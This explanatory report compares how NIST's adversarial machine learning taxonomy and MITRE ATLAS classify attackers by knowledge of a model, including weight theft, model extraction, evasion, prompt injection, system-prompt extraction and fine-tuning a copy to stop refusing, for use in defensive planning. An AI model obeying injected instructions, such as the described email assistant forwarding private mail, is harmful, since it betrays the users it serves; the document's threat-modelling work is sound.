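# White-box, gray-box and black-box attackers in NIST and MITRE ATLAS, and whether governments plan with them

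## What an attacker can know about a deployed model

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the way machine learning systems learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Researchers usually describe attackers partly by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge, a black-box attacker has little or none, and a gray-box attacker is in between. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses these three levels in its published taxonomy. ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks maintained by the American research organisation MITRE, instead lists full access to a model as a step an attacker can take. Government agencies now use AI systems in their own work, so it matters whether they expect an attacker who has a copy of the model.

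### The model and the system around it

A trained model is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called parameters, whose values are set by training. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, write it as f_θ(x), where x is the input, such as an image, and θ stands for the parameters. In the simple networks they study, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a list of further constants (the biases), and between layers a fixed rule replaces every negative number with zero. The architecture specifies how many layers there are, how wide each one is, and any constraints on the weights. One of their networks takes in 784 numbers, the pixels of a small picture of a handwritten digit, passes them through a layer of 128 units and puts out a single number. It has 784 × 128 weights in the first layer and 128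 in the second, or 100,480 in all. People often use "weights" loosely for all the parameters, including the biases.

The training data are the examples used to set the model's weights. An attacker who has the architecture and the training data still does not have the weights, because training is partly random and a second run produces different ones. A copy of the weights does not include the training data, but an attacker may be able to recover some of it. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov cite work in which researchers with full access to a face recognition model reconstructed identifiable pictures of people, and other work that extracted sensitive text from a language model.

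*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current final edition of the NIST taxonomy, describes the system in which a language model is usually deployed. The operator writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places before the user's input. Filters may screen the model's input and output. The software may also fetch documents or database rows and add them to the model's input, and it may let the model use tools, for instance to browse the web or run code. When the software feeds the results of such actions back to the model so that it can choose the next action, the whole system is an agent.

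An attacker may know any of these parts without knowing the rest. Someone who steals the weights may not know the system prompt or which filters are running, while an ordinary user can sometimes get the system prompt by asking for it. Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who used a small set of fixed queries, such as a request to repeat every sentence in the conversation, and recovered more than 60% of the prompts for some pairs of models and data sets.

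### Knowing, querying and changing

Knowing how a system works, querying it (sending it inputs and seeing the outputs) and changing it are separate abilities, and an attacker can have one without the others. Suppose a benefits office runs a language model on its internal network to sort claims. A former contractor who kept a copy of the weights knows the model in detail but can no longer query or change the office's system. A clerk who runs claims through the model can query it without having seen the weights. Someone who slips doctored records into the data for the next round of training can change the model without having examined its internals or queried it.

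The contractor can run and alter the copy, but this doesn't change the office's model. The copy is useful mainly for testing attacks. The contractor can try thousands of inputs unobserved, keep the one that works, and then find a way to submit it to the office's system, perhaps by filing a claim. This knowledge therefore does little harm to the office until the attacker combines it with some form of access to that system, though it may expose the people whose records were in the training data.

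Vassilev and colleagues also treat an attacker's capabilities and knowledge as separate dimensions in their taxonomy. For generative systems, which produce text or images, they list four capabilities: control of training data, query access, control of the model, and control of outside resources that the model will read. They add that an attacker who cannot modify anything may still need access to the parameters or the data to mount the stronger attacks.

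### Evasion and prompt injection

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that the model gets it wrong. Researchers usually require the change to be small. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) writes this limit as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures the distance between the original input x and the altered input x′, and ε is the most the attacker may change. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate for every pixel whether making it slightly lighter or darker would increase the model's error. The attacker then shifts all the pixels in the harmful direction, brings the result back within the limit and repeats. Vassilev and colleagues describe a physical version in which researchers put black and white stickers on road signs and a sign classifier misread them. In other settings, the size of the change hardly matters. A malware author,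 for example, can rewrite a program freely as long as it still does its damage. An attacker without the weights can estimate the same directions by querying the model, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also use a transfer attack, which means working out the altered input on a substitute model and then trying it on the target.

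Prompt injection exploits the fact that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. The system prompt, the user's question and the text of a retrieved web page all reach the model as one run of text, and nothing reliably marks which parts are instructions to follow. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in text the model will process. In one example from Vassilev and colleagues, an incoming message causes a model built into an email program to forward the user's private mail to the attacker. They call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker never interacts with the application. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. Neither form requires the model's weights, but an attacker who has them can use them to compute strings of text that override the model's restrictions. Strings found this way on a model with public weights sometimes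 work on models whose weights are not public.

### Why a model is unlike a cipher

Kerckhoffs's principle, long settled in cryptography, holds in its modern form that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. It comes from six rules for military ciphers that the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the second rule as a requirement that the system not depend on secrecy and that the enemy be able to steal it "without causing trouble". The third required, among other things, that keys be easy to change. An army that loses a cipher machine can then issue new keys and keep using the same system.

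Part of this carries over to machine learning as a rule for testing. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue that anyone who proposes a defence should assume an attacker who knows exactly how it works, because a defence that holds against such an attacker also holds against one who knows less, while the reverse does not follow. They allow the defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random noise generated anew for each input meets these conditions, but a single fixed set of random numbers added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

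The weights meet neither condition for a key well, though they seem the natural candidate. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov compare neural networks with ciphers. Designers build a cipher so that an enemy who chooses the messages and sees the encrypted results still cannot feasibly compute the key. Designers of neural networks aim for accuracy and don't try to protect the weights in this way. Using about three million queries and less than an hour, Carlini and colleagues recovered a network of roughly 100,000 parameters so closely that the copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. They assumed that the attacker knew the architecture and saw the outputs at full precision, and the network was tiny next to a modern language model. Vassilev and colleagues report that attacks on language models in commercial use have recovered only one layer of weights, up to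 certain symmetries, and the model's internal width.

Replacing leaked weights is also a poor remedy, because training is expensive and the new weights may not stop the thief. Changing a cipher's key makes the stolen key useless for new messages, but inputs that fool one model often fool another. Vassilev and colleagues connect this to the finding that different models learn overlapping boundaries between their categories. The old weights are therefore probably still useful for developing attacks on the new model.

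A cipher's designer can usually name the assumption on which its security depends, whereas a model's developer can mostly only list the attacks that have failed so far. Vassilev and colleagues write that widely used machine learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, by which they mean formal proofs of security under stated conditions. Cryptographers generally reserve the term for security against an enemy with unlimited computing power. Most everyday ciphers lack that too, and rely instead on problems that mathematicians believe to be hard. One exception among machine learning methods is randomised smoothing, which takes a classifier's most likely answer over many noisy copies of an input. It gives a provable guarantee, but only against small changes of a particular mathematical kind. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's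 incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for a security model in which operators continuously monitor and update their systems.

Keeping weights secret can still help. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov note that evasion is easy with full access to a model, and Vassilev and colleagues expect that preventing the extraction of a model can also prevent later attacks that depend on knowing it. No theorem establishes how much secrecy hinders an attacker, so that can only be judged from evidence.

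### The standing of the two reference works

NIST is a non-regulatory agency within the US Department of Commerce, and its 2025 taxonomy is voluntary guidance. Vassilev and colleagues, from NIST, the US and UK government AI institutes, Northeastern University and the technology company Cisco, state that it lacks the force of law. They limit its scope to attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leave attacks on the surrounding computers to conventional cybersecurity. The taxonomy therefore covers extracting a model through its outputs, but would ordinarily exclude breaking into a server to copy the weights file.

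Hamin (2026) published a draft of a new edition, also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*, on 9 November. It uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the 2025 text had "AI". The draft still classifies attacks partly by what the attacker knows. NIST (2026) describes the draft's focus as attacks on agentic systems and is taking comments until 18 December, so the 2025 edition stands for now.

MITRE is a not-for-profit that runs six federally funded research and development centres for US government agencies, according to its *R&D Centers* page. Its knowledge base ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is intended for informing analysts and developers, assessing threats and planning tests (MITRE, 2023). ATLAS lists tactics, which are an attacker's intermediate goals, and techniques, which are ways of reaching them. MITRE draws the entries from both real attacks and realistic demonstrations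 by security teams, so a technique's presence in ATLAS does not prove that a criminal or a foreign service has used it. The contents change quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report a move to monthly releases, more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a project with industry, and a filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones.

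### The question and the evidence

How much does an attacker gain by holding the weights of the model that the victim runs? Do government deployers, the agencies and armed services that use AI in their own work, plan for an attacker who has them? NIST and MITRE define the terms, with some differences that matter here, but their definitions don't measure the gain. Recorded attacks show what real attackers had to work with, at least in the cases that somebody noticed and made public. Official security guidance shows what government deployers are told to assume. Checking whether they act on it requires records of practice, which are harder to find because agencies have good reason not to publish the details of how they defend their systems.

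## How NIST defines the three levels of attacker knowledge

NIST's 2025 taxonomy defines white-box, gray-box and black-box attacks in section 2.1.4. The section is in the part on predictive AI, meaning models that sort inputs into categories or estimate a number, but a later paragraph extends the definitions to generative AI. Vassilev and colleagues aim to provide a standard terminology that unifies earlier work, so their exact wording matters. However, they classify an attacker who has a model's weights but not its training data as gray-box in section 2.1.4 and as white-box in several other passages.

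### The definitions in section 2.1.4

In the general definition, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the machine learning system, "including the training data, model architecture, and model hyperparameters". Hyperparameters are settings the developer chooses, such as how far the training program moves the model's weights at each step. The list does not mention the weights themselves, which the model learns during training, but "including" means the list need not be complete, and an attacker with full knowledge would presumably have them.

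Vassilev and colleagues may have left out the weights because they introduce this part of the taxonomy as the attacker's knowledge of the learning process. The weights are an output of that process, not an input like training data, architecture and hyperparameters.

Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions. Researchers study them mainly to test a system against a worst-case adversary and to find out whether proposed defences work. Researchers have often tested defences only against weak attackers before publishing them, and stronger attacks have then broken them. One group got past 13 published defences. Vassilev and colleagues therefore want people who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, though they admit that this is slow and difficult and that evaluations are often less rigorous as a result.

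The white-box definition also covers adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they target. Full knowledge therefore includes knowledge of any filters and detectors around the model. A tester who has the weights but doesn't know about the output filter doesn't meet this standard, and the test could make the system look safer than it is.

A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system. The attacker may be able to query the model but has no other information about how its developer trained it. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they need no inside knowledge and use interfaces that are already open for normal use. They base this on what the attacks require, and only recorded cases can show whether real attackers work this way. When discussing generative AI, they also put systems with deliberately obscured or misleading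 information at the black-box end, so an attacker given a false description of the model would belong there too.

Black-box attackers can learn very different amounts from each query. In what the taxonomy calls a score-based attack, the model returns its confidence in each possible answer, so the attacker can see how those scores change with the input. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the final answer. Language model services also differ, since some return the probabilities of the words they produce or let the user adjust how random the output is. For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues describe these as differences in query access, which is a capability.

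Gray-box covers everything between white-box and black-box. Vassilev and colleagues' two main examples are an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, and one who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. They add that researchers often assume a gray-box attacker has other data resembling the training data, or knows the feature representation, which is how the system turns a raw input into numbers for the model. For example, a malware detector might first reduce each program to a list of properties, such as its size and the functions it calls. An attacker who knows the list knows which changes to a program will alter the model's input.

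On the broadest reading of section 2.1.4, a white-box attacker knows the model's training data, architecture, hyperparameters, weights and defences, and a black-box attacker knows none of these or almost none. Five items allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations of knowledge. If a black-box attacker knows none of them, 30 combinations are gray-box, although a few make little practical sense, such as knowing the weights but not the architecture.

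An attacker who knows everything another attacker knows can do whatever the other can, but many gray-box attackers can't be ranked this way because each knows something the other doesn't. For example, an attacker with {D, A, H} can train a substitute model and hope that attacks on it transfer to the real one, while an attacker with {A, θ} can calculate attacks on the deployed model directly. Both fit NIST's definition of gray-box, so an agency that orders "gray-box testing" might get testers who have the weights or testers who have never seen them.

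### Knowledge, capabilities and model control

Separately from knowledge, NIST lists six capabilities for attackers of predictive systems. Four are control over the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs the deployed model receives (which NIST calls testing data) and the source code of the learning algorithm. The fifth is query access. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction on attackers who can add examples to the training data but can't choose their labels.

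Vassilev and colleagues define model control as the ability to control the model's parameters. It is the capability closest to holding the weights, and the two are easy to confuse. An attacker with model control might plant a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave whenever an input contains a certain pattern. In federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data, a dishonest participant might send in harmful updates.

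An attacker can have this control without knowing the weights. Some companies offer a fine-tuning service, which lets customers train the company's model further on their own examples. The customer changes the weights but may never see them. Vassilev and colleagues list such services as a route to model control. An attacker can also know the weights without having this control, like the former contractor in the benefits office example.

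Vassilev and colleagues make this distinction slightly less clear by also listing openly accessible weights as a route to model control. Anyone who downloads the weights can alter their copy, but how much that helps depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants the model's help with forbidden requests can train a private copy to stop refusing them, which NIST calls fine-tuning circumvention. But if the aim is to make a benefits office pay false claims, an altered copy does nothing until the office installs it. The taxonomy covers that possibility under supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker offers a poisoned model for others to build on. Vassilev and colleagues cite evidence that hidden triggers in such models can survive further training by the user.

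The definition leaves out parameters, but the passage on capabilities a few lines above it mentions them among the things a white-box attacker may need to know.

### Where a weight-holding adversary falls

A weight-holding adversary has the weights of the model the victim deployed, however the adversary got them. Most such adversaries probably lack the training data, since even developers who publish a model often keep the data private. The second gray-box example in section 2.1.4 describes exactly this adversary, who has the weights but not the training data.

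Section 2.2.1, on white-box evasion, defines the white-box attacker differently. Vassilev and colleagues write there that this attacker has full knowledge of the architecture and parameters, "as discussed in Section 2.1.4". But the definition in Section 2.1.4 includes the training data and not the parameters.

The narrower wording suits evasion, because the attack needs no training data. The attacker wants to raise the model's loss, L(f_θ(x), y), which measures how far the output for input x is from the correct label y. The gradient of the loss, written ∇ₓL, gives the rate at which the loss would rise with a small increase in each part of the input. The fast gradient sign method, one of the early attacks in NIST's account, takes a single step:

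x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f_θ(x), y))

Here ε is again the limit on the change, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each component of the gradient. To calculate x′, the attacker needs the architecture, the weights, the input and its label. θ was learned from the training data, but the formula doesn't use that data, so having it would not help with this calculation.

The general definition of white-box knowledge does not work for privacy attacks because it includes the training data. In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, and someone who already had the data could simply look. Vassilev and colleagues therefore describe white-box membership inference as an attack by someone who knows the model's architecture and parameters. They treat property inference in much the same way, as an attack in which someone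 with access to the full model estimates a fact about the training set as a whole, such as the share of records with a sensitive attribute.

They also cite researchers who reconstructed training examples from the parameters of fairly simple classifiers. If an attacker was gray-box because they had a model's weights but not its training data, doing this would give them some of that data.

The passage on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, also suggests that white-box access doesn't require the training data. Vassilev and colleagues write that these models offer "ready white-box access", which makes them useful for developing attacks to try on closed systems. They observe elsewhere that few developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build, publish key details about their data sources. If white-box access required the training data,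 most open-weight models wouldn't provide it.

The table sets out how each passage in the 2025 edition would classify a weight-holding adversary who lacks the training data.

| Passage in Vassilev and colleagues | What the attacker has | Level of the weight-holding adversary |
|---|---|---|
| General white-box definition (2.1.4) | Full knowledge, including training data, architecture and hyperparameters | Below white-box |
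| Gray-box example (2.1.4) | The model and its parameters, without the training data | Gray-box |
| White-box evasion (2.2.1) | Architecture and parameters | White-box |
| Membership inference (2.4.2) | Architecture and parameters | White-box |
| Property inference (2.4.3) | The full model | White-box |
| After model extraction (2.4.4) | Architecture and weights learned from the model | White-box or gray-box |
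| Generative AI (3.1.3) | Full knowledge of the system, including weights | Depends on what else the adversary knows |
| Open-weight models (3.3.1) | Published weights | White-box |

The generative AI wording is the hardest to apply. Unlike the general definition, it mentions the weights, but only as one part of full knowledge of the system, and it then refers the reader back to section 2.1.4. It is also unclear what "system" covers, because Vassilev and colleagues say in their notes for readers that the word may sometimes mean the broader organisational or social setting. On that reading, hardly anyone has full knowledge, perhaps not even the staff who run the system. Even on a narrow reading, a deployed language model has a system prompt, filters and perhaps tools, none of which are included in a copy of the weights.

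The former contractor could therefore get three labels. The contractor is white-box under the evasion wording, because the copy provides the architecture and weights, but gray-box under section 2.1.4, unless they also took the training records home. The label under the generative AI wording depends on whether the contractor also knows the office's prompt and filters, and whether the office has changed them since.

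One can reconcile some of this by treating section 2.1.4 as the upper limit of what an attacker could know and the later sections as statements of how much each attack needs. Specialists probably read it that way. Researchers usually state in each paper what their attacker has, so the loose label causes them little trouble. But the cross-reference in section 2.2.1 presents the two definitions as the same, and the gray-box example explicitly includes an adversary who has the model's weights.

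The narrower meaning better matches how NIST uses "white-box" when it describes particular attacks. In the passages on evasion, membership inference and property inference, a white-box attacker needs the model but not its training data. The difference could mislead an agency that takes "gray-box" to mean a milder threat, since an attacker with the weights can compute evasion attacks just as well without the training data. A test plan is safer if it lists what testers will receive, such as the deployed weights, the system prompt and a description of the filters.

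"White-box" also describes an attacker's knowledge of one particular model. A transfer attack involves a white-box attack on a substitute model, but Vassilev and colleagues count it among the methods for black-box settings because the attacker may know nothing about the target's internals. A report that an attacker "used a white-box method" therefore doesn't establish that anyone had the target's weights.

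### How much the levels shape the taxonomy

The document defines the three levels at the start but makes limited use of them afterwards. It has separate sections for white-box and black-box evasion attacks, and it uses the levels to help describe some privacy attacks. The diagrams summarising the taxonomy instead classify attacks by the attacker's goal and then by the capabilities each attack needs.

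The index follows a similar order, giving each kind of attack an identifier and sorting the entries by type of system and by goal. Only one entry, black-box evasion (NISTAML.025), names a level. General evasion is NISTAML.022, and there is no identifier for white-box evasion or any gray-box attack. An analyst who tags an incident NISTAML.022 hasn't recorded whether the attacker had the weights. This matters because other documents may use only the identifiers. Cisco, whose staff helped write the 2025 edition, promotes the index as an easier way for outside documents to refer to techniques.

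The glossary has entries for model control and query access, both of which the main text explains, but none for white-box, gray-box or black-box. Vassilev and colleagues say the glossary covers terms that the main text uses without defining, which might account for the missing entries but not for the two it includes.

For generative AI, NIST covers the levels in one short paragraph that refers back to section 2.1.4. The terms appear again in passing, as in the remark about open-weight models, but NIST divides the attacks mainly into direct prompting and indirect prompt injection, not by attacker knowledge. Hiding instructions in a web page is called indirect prompt injection whether the attacker has the model's weights or knows nothing about the model.

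This arrangement is reasonable for a catalogue of attacks, because many attacks have versions that need different amounts of knowledge. But a deployer can use NIST's categories and identifiers throughout a security plan without stating whether the attacker has the model's weights.

### Model extraction and the attacker's next step

An attacker's level of knowledge can change. Section 2.4.4 covers model extraction, in which an attacker who starts without the architecture or weights works them out by submitting queries. Vassilev and colleagues say that this is often a step towards other attacks rather than the final aim. Once the attacker knows the architecture and weights, they can use the stronger methods typical of "white-box or gray-box settings", a phrase that leaves open which of the two labels then applies.

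NIST describes three approaches to extracting a model. The first treats the network as a set of equations and solves for its weights using chosen inputs and the resulting outputs. The second uses learning methods to choose informative queries, so the attacker needs fewer. The third uses a side channel, meaning some physical or indirect effect of running the model. Researchers have recovered simple networks from the electromagnetic signals their hardware gives off. They have also used Rowhammer, a technique that disturbs neighbouring memory cells, to extract information about larger image classifiers. Rowhammer only works if the attacker already controls a program on the same machine as the victim's model.

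Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that extracting an exact copy of a model is impossible. One obstacle is that if two units in the same layer swap places and keep their connections, every output of the network stays the same, so no number of queries can reveal the original order. But the attacker doesn't need the original order to fool the model. A copy that gives the same output for every input also has the same gradients with respect to the input, so an attack calculated on it works on the original too. If the copy only behaves similarly, the attacker has to rely on a transfer attack, which may not work.

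The same line of work found that even obtaining a functionally equivalent copy is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. This result concerns the worst cases and doesn't protect every network, as Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov showed with their near-exact copy of a small one.

Defences against extraction include limiting queries, monitoring for suspicious ones, and designing hardware or software to leak less through side channels. Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around these defences. Differential privacy, a mathematical method that limits how much an output can reveal about any one training record, does not guarantee protection against extraction because it protects the training data, not the model. These weaknesses are discouraging for an agency that relies on keeping a model secret while letting many people query it,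 although the extraction from commercial language models that Vassilev and colleagues report was only partial.

NIST's treatment of extraction also shows a limit of classifying attackers by level, since the levels describe what an attacker knows at one moment. An operator who classes outsiders as black-box at launch may be wrong a month later, after a successful extraction or the theft of a weights file, and may see no sign of the change.

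### What NIST leaves to the deployer

In section 4.2.5, on risk management, Vassilev and colleagues say the taxonomy deliberately leaves out the key question of how an organisation should decide whether to develop or use an AI system, given the growing variety of attacks and the limits of the available defences. The executive summary also makes no recommendation on how much risk to accept, because the answer depends so much on the setting. So an agency can use section 2.1.4 to describe an attacker who has its model's weights, but the taxonomy doesn't cover whether to plan for one.

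The section does offer some material for the decision. It refers to other NIST work on risk, including profiles for generative AI, and describes red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail before attackers do. It also reports two theoretical limits. Using another model to detect forbidden outputs can't prevent all of them. And if a language model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour, so training that only makes it rarer still leaves such a prompt.

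Vassilev and colleagues still think that testing before deployment is worthwhile, because it can close off many routes and make an attack too hard for would-be attackers. Whether it does depends on who they are. A prompt that takes an ordinary user months to find by trial and error might take much less time for someone who can run calculations on the model's weights. NIST's argument for testing therefore depends on an assumption about the attacker's knowledge, which the deployer has to make.

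NIST's advice on prompting attacks partly avoids the issue. Because models remain so vulnerable, NIST suggests designing systems on the assumption that the model will produce malicious output if malicious people can reach it. The benefits office could, for instance, require a clerk to approve every payment and keep the model away from records it doesn't need. These measures would limit the damage from both an outsider's lucky guess and the contractor's carefully calculated input. They wouldn't help if the system exists to make the very judgement under attack, as with a model that decides which of a million claims a clerk will ever look at.

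### From the 2019 draft to the 2026 draft

NIST used the three levels well before the 2025 edition. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), published as draft NISTIR 8269, drew on more than a dozen surveys of the research. Elham Tabassi was at NIST and the other four authors were at MITRE. The draft divided attacks by target, technique and knowledge. It did not yet have a separate heading for capabilities, and it listed access to training data among the techniques.

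Their outline gives a black-box attacker samples or an oracle, meaning a model that answers the attacker's queries. It lists the architecture, parameter values, training method and training data under gray-box and nothing under white-box, presumably because a white-box attacker has everything on the gray-box list. If so, an attacker with only the parameter values is gray-box, as in section 2.1.4 of the 2025 edition. The broad meaning of "white-box" therefore seems to go back to NIST's first attempt at a taxonomy.

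Tabassi and colleagues tied their work to risk assessment more closely than the later edition does. They arranged it around attacks, defences and consequences, to match the threats, vulnerabilities and impacts in NIST's general risk assessment guide. They didn't estimate how likely or harmful any attack would be, which they expected to depend heavily on where an organisation used the model.

On 8 March 2023, NIST withdrew the 2019 draft and released its replacement, a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Oprea and Vassilev (2023), which was open for comment until the end of September. MITRE staff were no longer among the authors. By 2025 the taxonomy had its separate list of capabilities and the definitions quoted above, and it cited ATLAS as a catalogue of demonstrated attacks.

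SP 2400-102 E2026 is a draft open for comment, so its text can still change. Five of the 2025 edition's six authors wrote it, including Hamin. Apart from the change to "SI", its abstract repeats the 2025 abstract almost word for word. NIST says the draft has a new index for attacks on agentic systems alongside the general one. Neither the abstract nor the announcement mentions white-box, gray-box or black-box attackers, or specifies what full knowledge of an agent would include.

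The three levels are harder to apply to agents than to the image classifiers from which much of this vocabulary comes. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues note that an agent may have a memory or the ability to plan, and warn that attackers could hijack one to run code or steal data. They don't define the levels for agents, but full knowledge might reasonably include an agent's tools, permissions and memory, and the documents it is about to read.

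Some of that knowledge goes out of date quickly. A stolen copy of the weights stays accurate until the operator updates the model, whereas an agent's memory can change with every task. An attacker might therefore have all the weights of an agent's model and still not know which tools the agent can currently use or what it has stored from recent tasks. Such an attacker has white-box knowledge of the model but close to black-box knowledge of the rest of the system.

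## How MITRE ATLAS records full access to a model

MITRE built ATLAS around what attackers do, so an analyst can use it to record how someone obtained a model and what they did next, whereas NIST's levels describe what an attacker knows at one moment. Version 2026.07 of the catalogue's data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), contains 16 tactics and 37 mitigations (measures a defender can take). Its newest entries date from 31 July. The September 2025 version had 15 tactics and 26 mitigations, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). Because MITRE now releases a version every month, citations of an entry should include the version.

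### The matrix

MITRE displays ATLAS as a matrix, with a column for each tactic and its techniques listed underneath. The data file links each technique to the tactics it achieves, each mitigation to the techniques it counters, and each case study to the techniques the attackers used, in order. One technique can serve several tactics. Evade AI Model, for example, appears under Initial Access, Defense Evasion and Impact, because fooling a model may get an attacker into a system, keep them hidden there or be the purpose of the attack.

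Fourteen of the tactics have counterparts in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The exceptions are AI Model Access, in which the attacker gains some level of access to a model, and AI Attack Staging, in which the attacker prepares an attack on it.

ATLAS records full access to a model as a technique, Full AI Model Access (AML.T0044). It is one of four techniques under the tactic AI Model Access (AML.TA0000), and many attackers use one of the others. Tactics are the nearest thing ATLAS has to stages, but attackers don't always follow the order of its columns. AI Model Access is fourth and Exfiltration, the theft of data from a network, is fifteenth, yet someone stealing a model's weights has to exfiltrate them before studying them on their own computer. In one Microsoft security exercise in ATLAS, the testers stole a model file, used it to develop their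 attack and only then turned to the live model.

### Four kinds of model access

MITRE's *AI Model Access* tactic ranges from full knowledge of a model's internals to access to the physical place where a system collects its data. The table lists its four techniques, each with a maturity rating that shows how much evidence there is for it. An API (application programming interface) is a channel through which one program sends requests to another.

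| Technique | What the attacker can do | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| AI Model Inference API Access (AML.T0040) | Send inputs to the model through its API and read the outputs | Realized |
| AI-Enabled Product or Service (AML.T0047) | Reach the model indirectly, by using a product built on it | Realized |
| Physical Environment Access (AML.T0041) | Change what the system's cameras or other sensors pick up | Demonstrated |
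| Full AI Model Access (AML.T0044) | Study the model's architecture and parameters | Demonstrated |

MITRE introduced the ratings in September 2025. A technique is rated "Feasible" if it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" if it has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident. The ratings don't measure how likely an attack is or how much harm it would do.

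MITRE rates full access as Demonstrated, which means it has evidence from tests but has not credited the technique to a real attacker. This does not prove that no attacker has had full access. A thief who studies a model offline gives the victim little to notice, and the victim may not publish what it does notice. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) explains that outsiders can propose techniques and case studies, so the ratings probably also depend on what people choose to submit.

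MITRE rates a related technique, Exfiltration via Cyber Means (AML.T0025), as Realized. This rating doesn't show that attackers have stolen weights, because the technique covers the theft of any AI files "or other information". In one incident labeled with this technique, a malicious software package copied login keys and personal files from developers' computers.

### What "full" covers

MITRE defines full access as "complete knowledge of the model architecture, its parameters, and class ontology". The class ontology is the set of categories the model can output, such as the kinds of object a camera system can detect. MITRE's definition doesn't mention training data, hyperparameters or defences, all of which fall within NIST's general definition of a white-box attacker.

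MITRE also calls this access "white-box", so an adversary who has the weights but not the training data is white-box in ATLAS. Section 2.1.4 of NIST's taxonomy gives the same adversary as an example of gray-box. ATLAS's use of the term is closer to NIST's narrower wording for evasion attacks.

The class ontology requirement is hard to apply to language models, because a model that writes free text has no fixed list of categories. MITRE applies Full AI Model Access to predictive, generative and agentic AI, but its technique for discovering a model's ontology only to predictive AI. If an operator uses a language model to sort documents, the categories may be listed in the system prompt, so a thief could have every parameter without knowing the categories. MITRE's definition is unclear on whether this thief has full access. It seems reasonable to say so, since the thief knows everything about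 the model itself and lacks only part of the system around it.

An attacker can have full access to a model without copying it. MITRE writes that an attacker with full access may go on to exfiltrate the model. An intruder who can read the weights on an agency's server already meets the definition, but must work on that server, where the agency might notice.

### How attackers get the weights

Some attackers can download models. Under Acquire Public AI Artifacts (AML.T0002), an attacker searches code repositories, cloud storage and the victim's own websites for models, data sets and configuration files. MITRE notes that an attacker who finds parts of the model the victim runs can use them directly to craft an attack. Otherwise, the attacker may find a similar model to practise on. Even a private model may be inside a phone app that anyone can download. When researchers extracted models from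 Android apps this way, MITRE recorded the result as full access.

Theft usually takes more steps. An intruder might log in with a stolen password (Valid Accounts, AML.T0012), find the model files (Discover AI Artifacts, AML.T0007), gather them (AI Artifact Collection, AML.T0035) and send them out (Exfiltration via Cyber Means). An insider with permission to open the files could skip many of these steps. ATLAS is more useful here than NIST's taxonomy, because NIST leaves such break-ins to conventional cybersecurity.

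MITRE doesn't always apply the full access label (AML.T0044) after a theft. For the Microsoft exercise, it recorded that the testers collected and exfiltrated the model file and then carried out a white-box attack, but the only technique it listed under AI Model Access was their later use of the API. An analyst who searched only for AML.T0044 would miss this case.

An attacker can also copy a model by querying it, though the copy is usually less exact. In Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002), the attacker sends the model many inputs, records the outputs and trains a separate model to give the same answers. MITRE calls the result a "functional copy". It may behave much like the original but have a different architecture and different weights. The attacker therefore has full access to the copy but not complete knowledge of the target's parameters, so the technique shouldn't count as full access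 to the target. MITRE writes that proxy models, which attackers use as stand-ins, "simulate complete access to the target model", which supports this reading.

MITRE also describes this process, in almost the same words, as Train Proxy via Replication (AML.T0005.001). The two entries differ mainly in the attacker's purpose. Extraction, listed under Exfiltration, covers attackers who want the model itself, for instance to avoid paying for each query, while Replication, listed under AI Attack Staging, covers those who want a copy to practise attacks on.

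Neither entry covers solving for the weights mathematically or reading them through a side channel, though these methods can bring an attacker much closer to full access. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov made a near-exact copy of a small network, which meets MITRE's definition in substance even though they got it by sending queries.

### From full access to an attack

An attacker who has the weights can use White-Box Optimization (AML.T0043.000), adjusting an input by calculating directly on the target model. The fast gradient sign method is one example. MITRE says that inputs made this way are the most effective against the target, and that attacks through an API are generally less effective and need more queries. It gives no measurements to support this ranking.

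The attacker then tests the input, a step that MITRE calls Verify Attack (AML.T0042). If the attacker tests through an API, the victim can log the queries and perhaps block them. Testing on a copy leaves the victim nothing to log, and the attacker can wait for a convenient time to attack. One successful input may also work on many devices that run the same model. MITRE acknowledges that this kind of preparation is difficult to mitigate because the attacker can do it offline.

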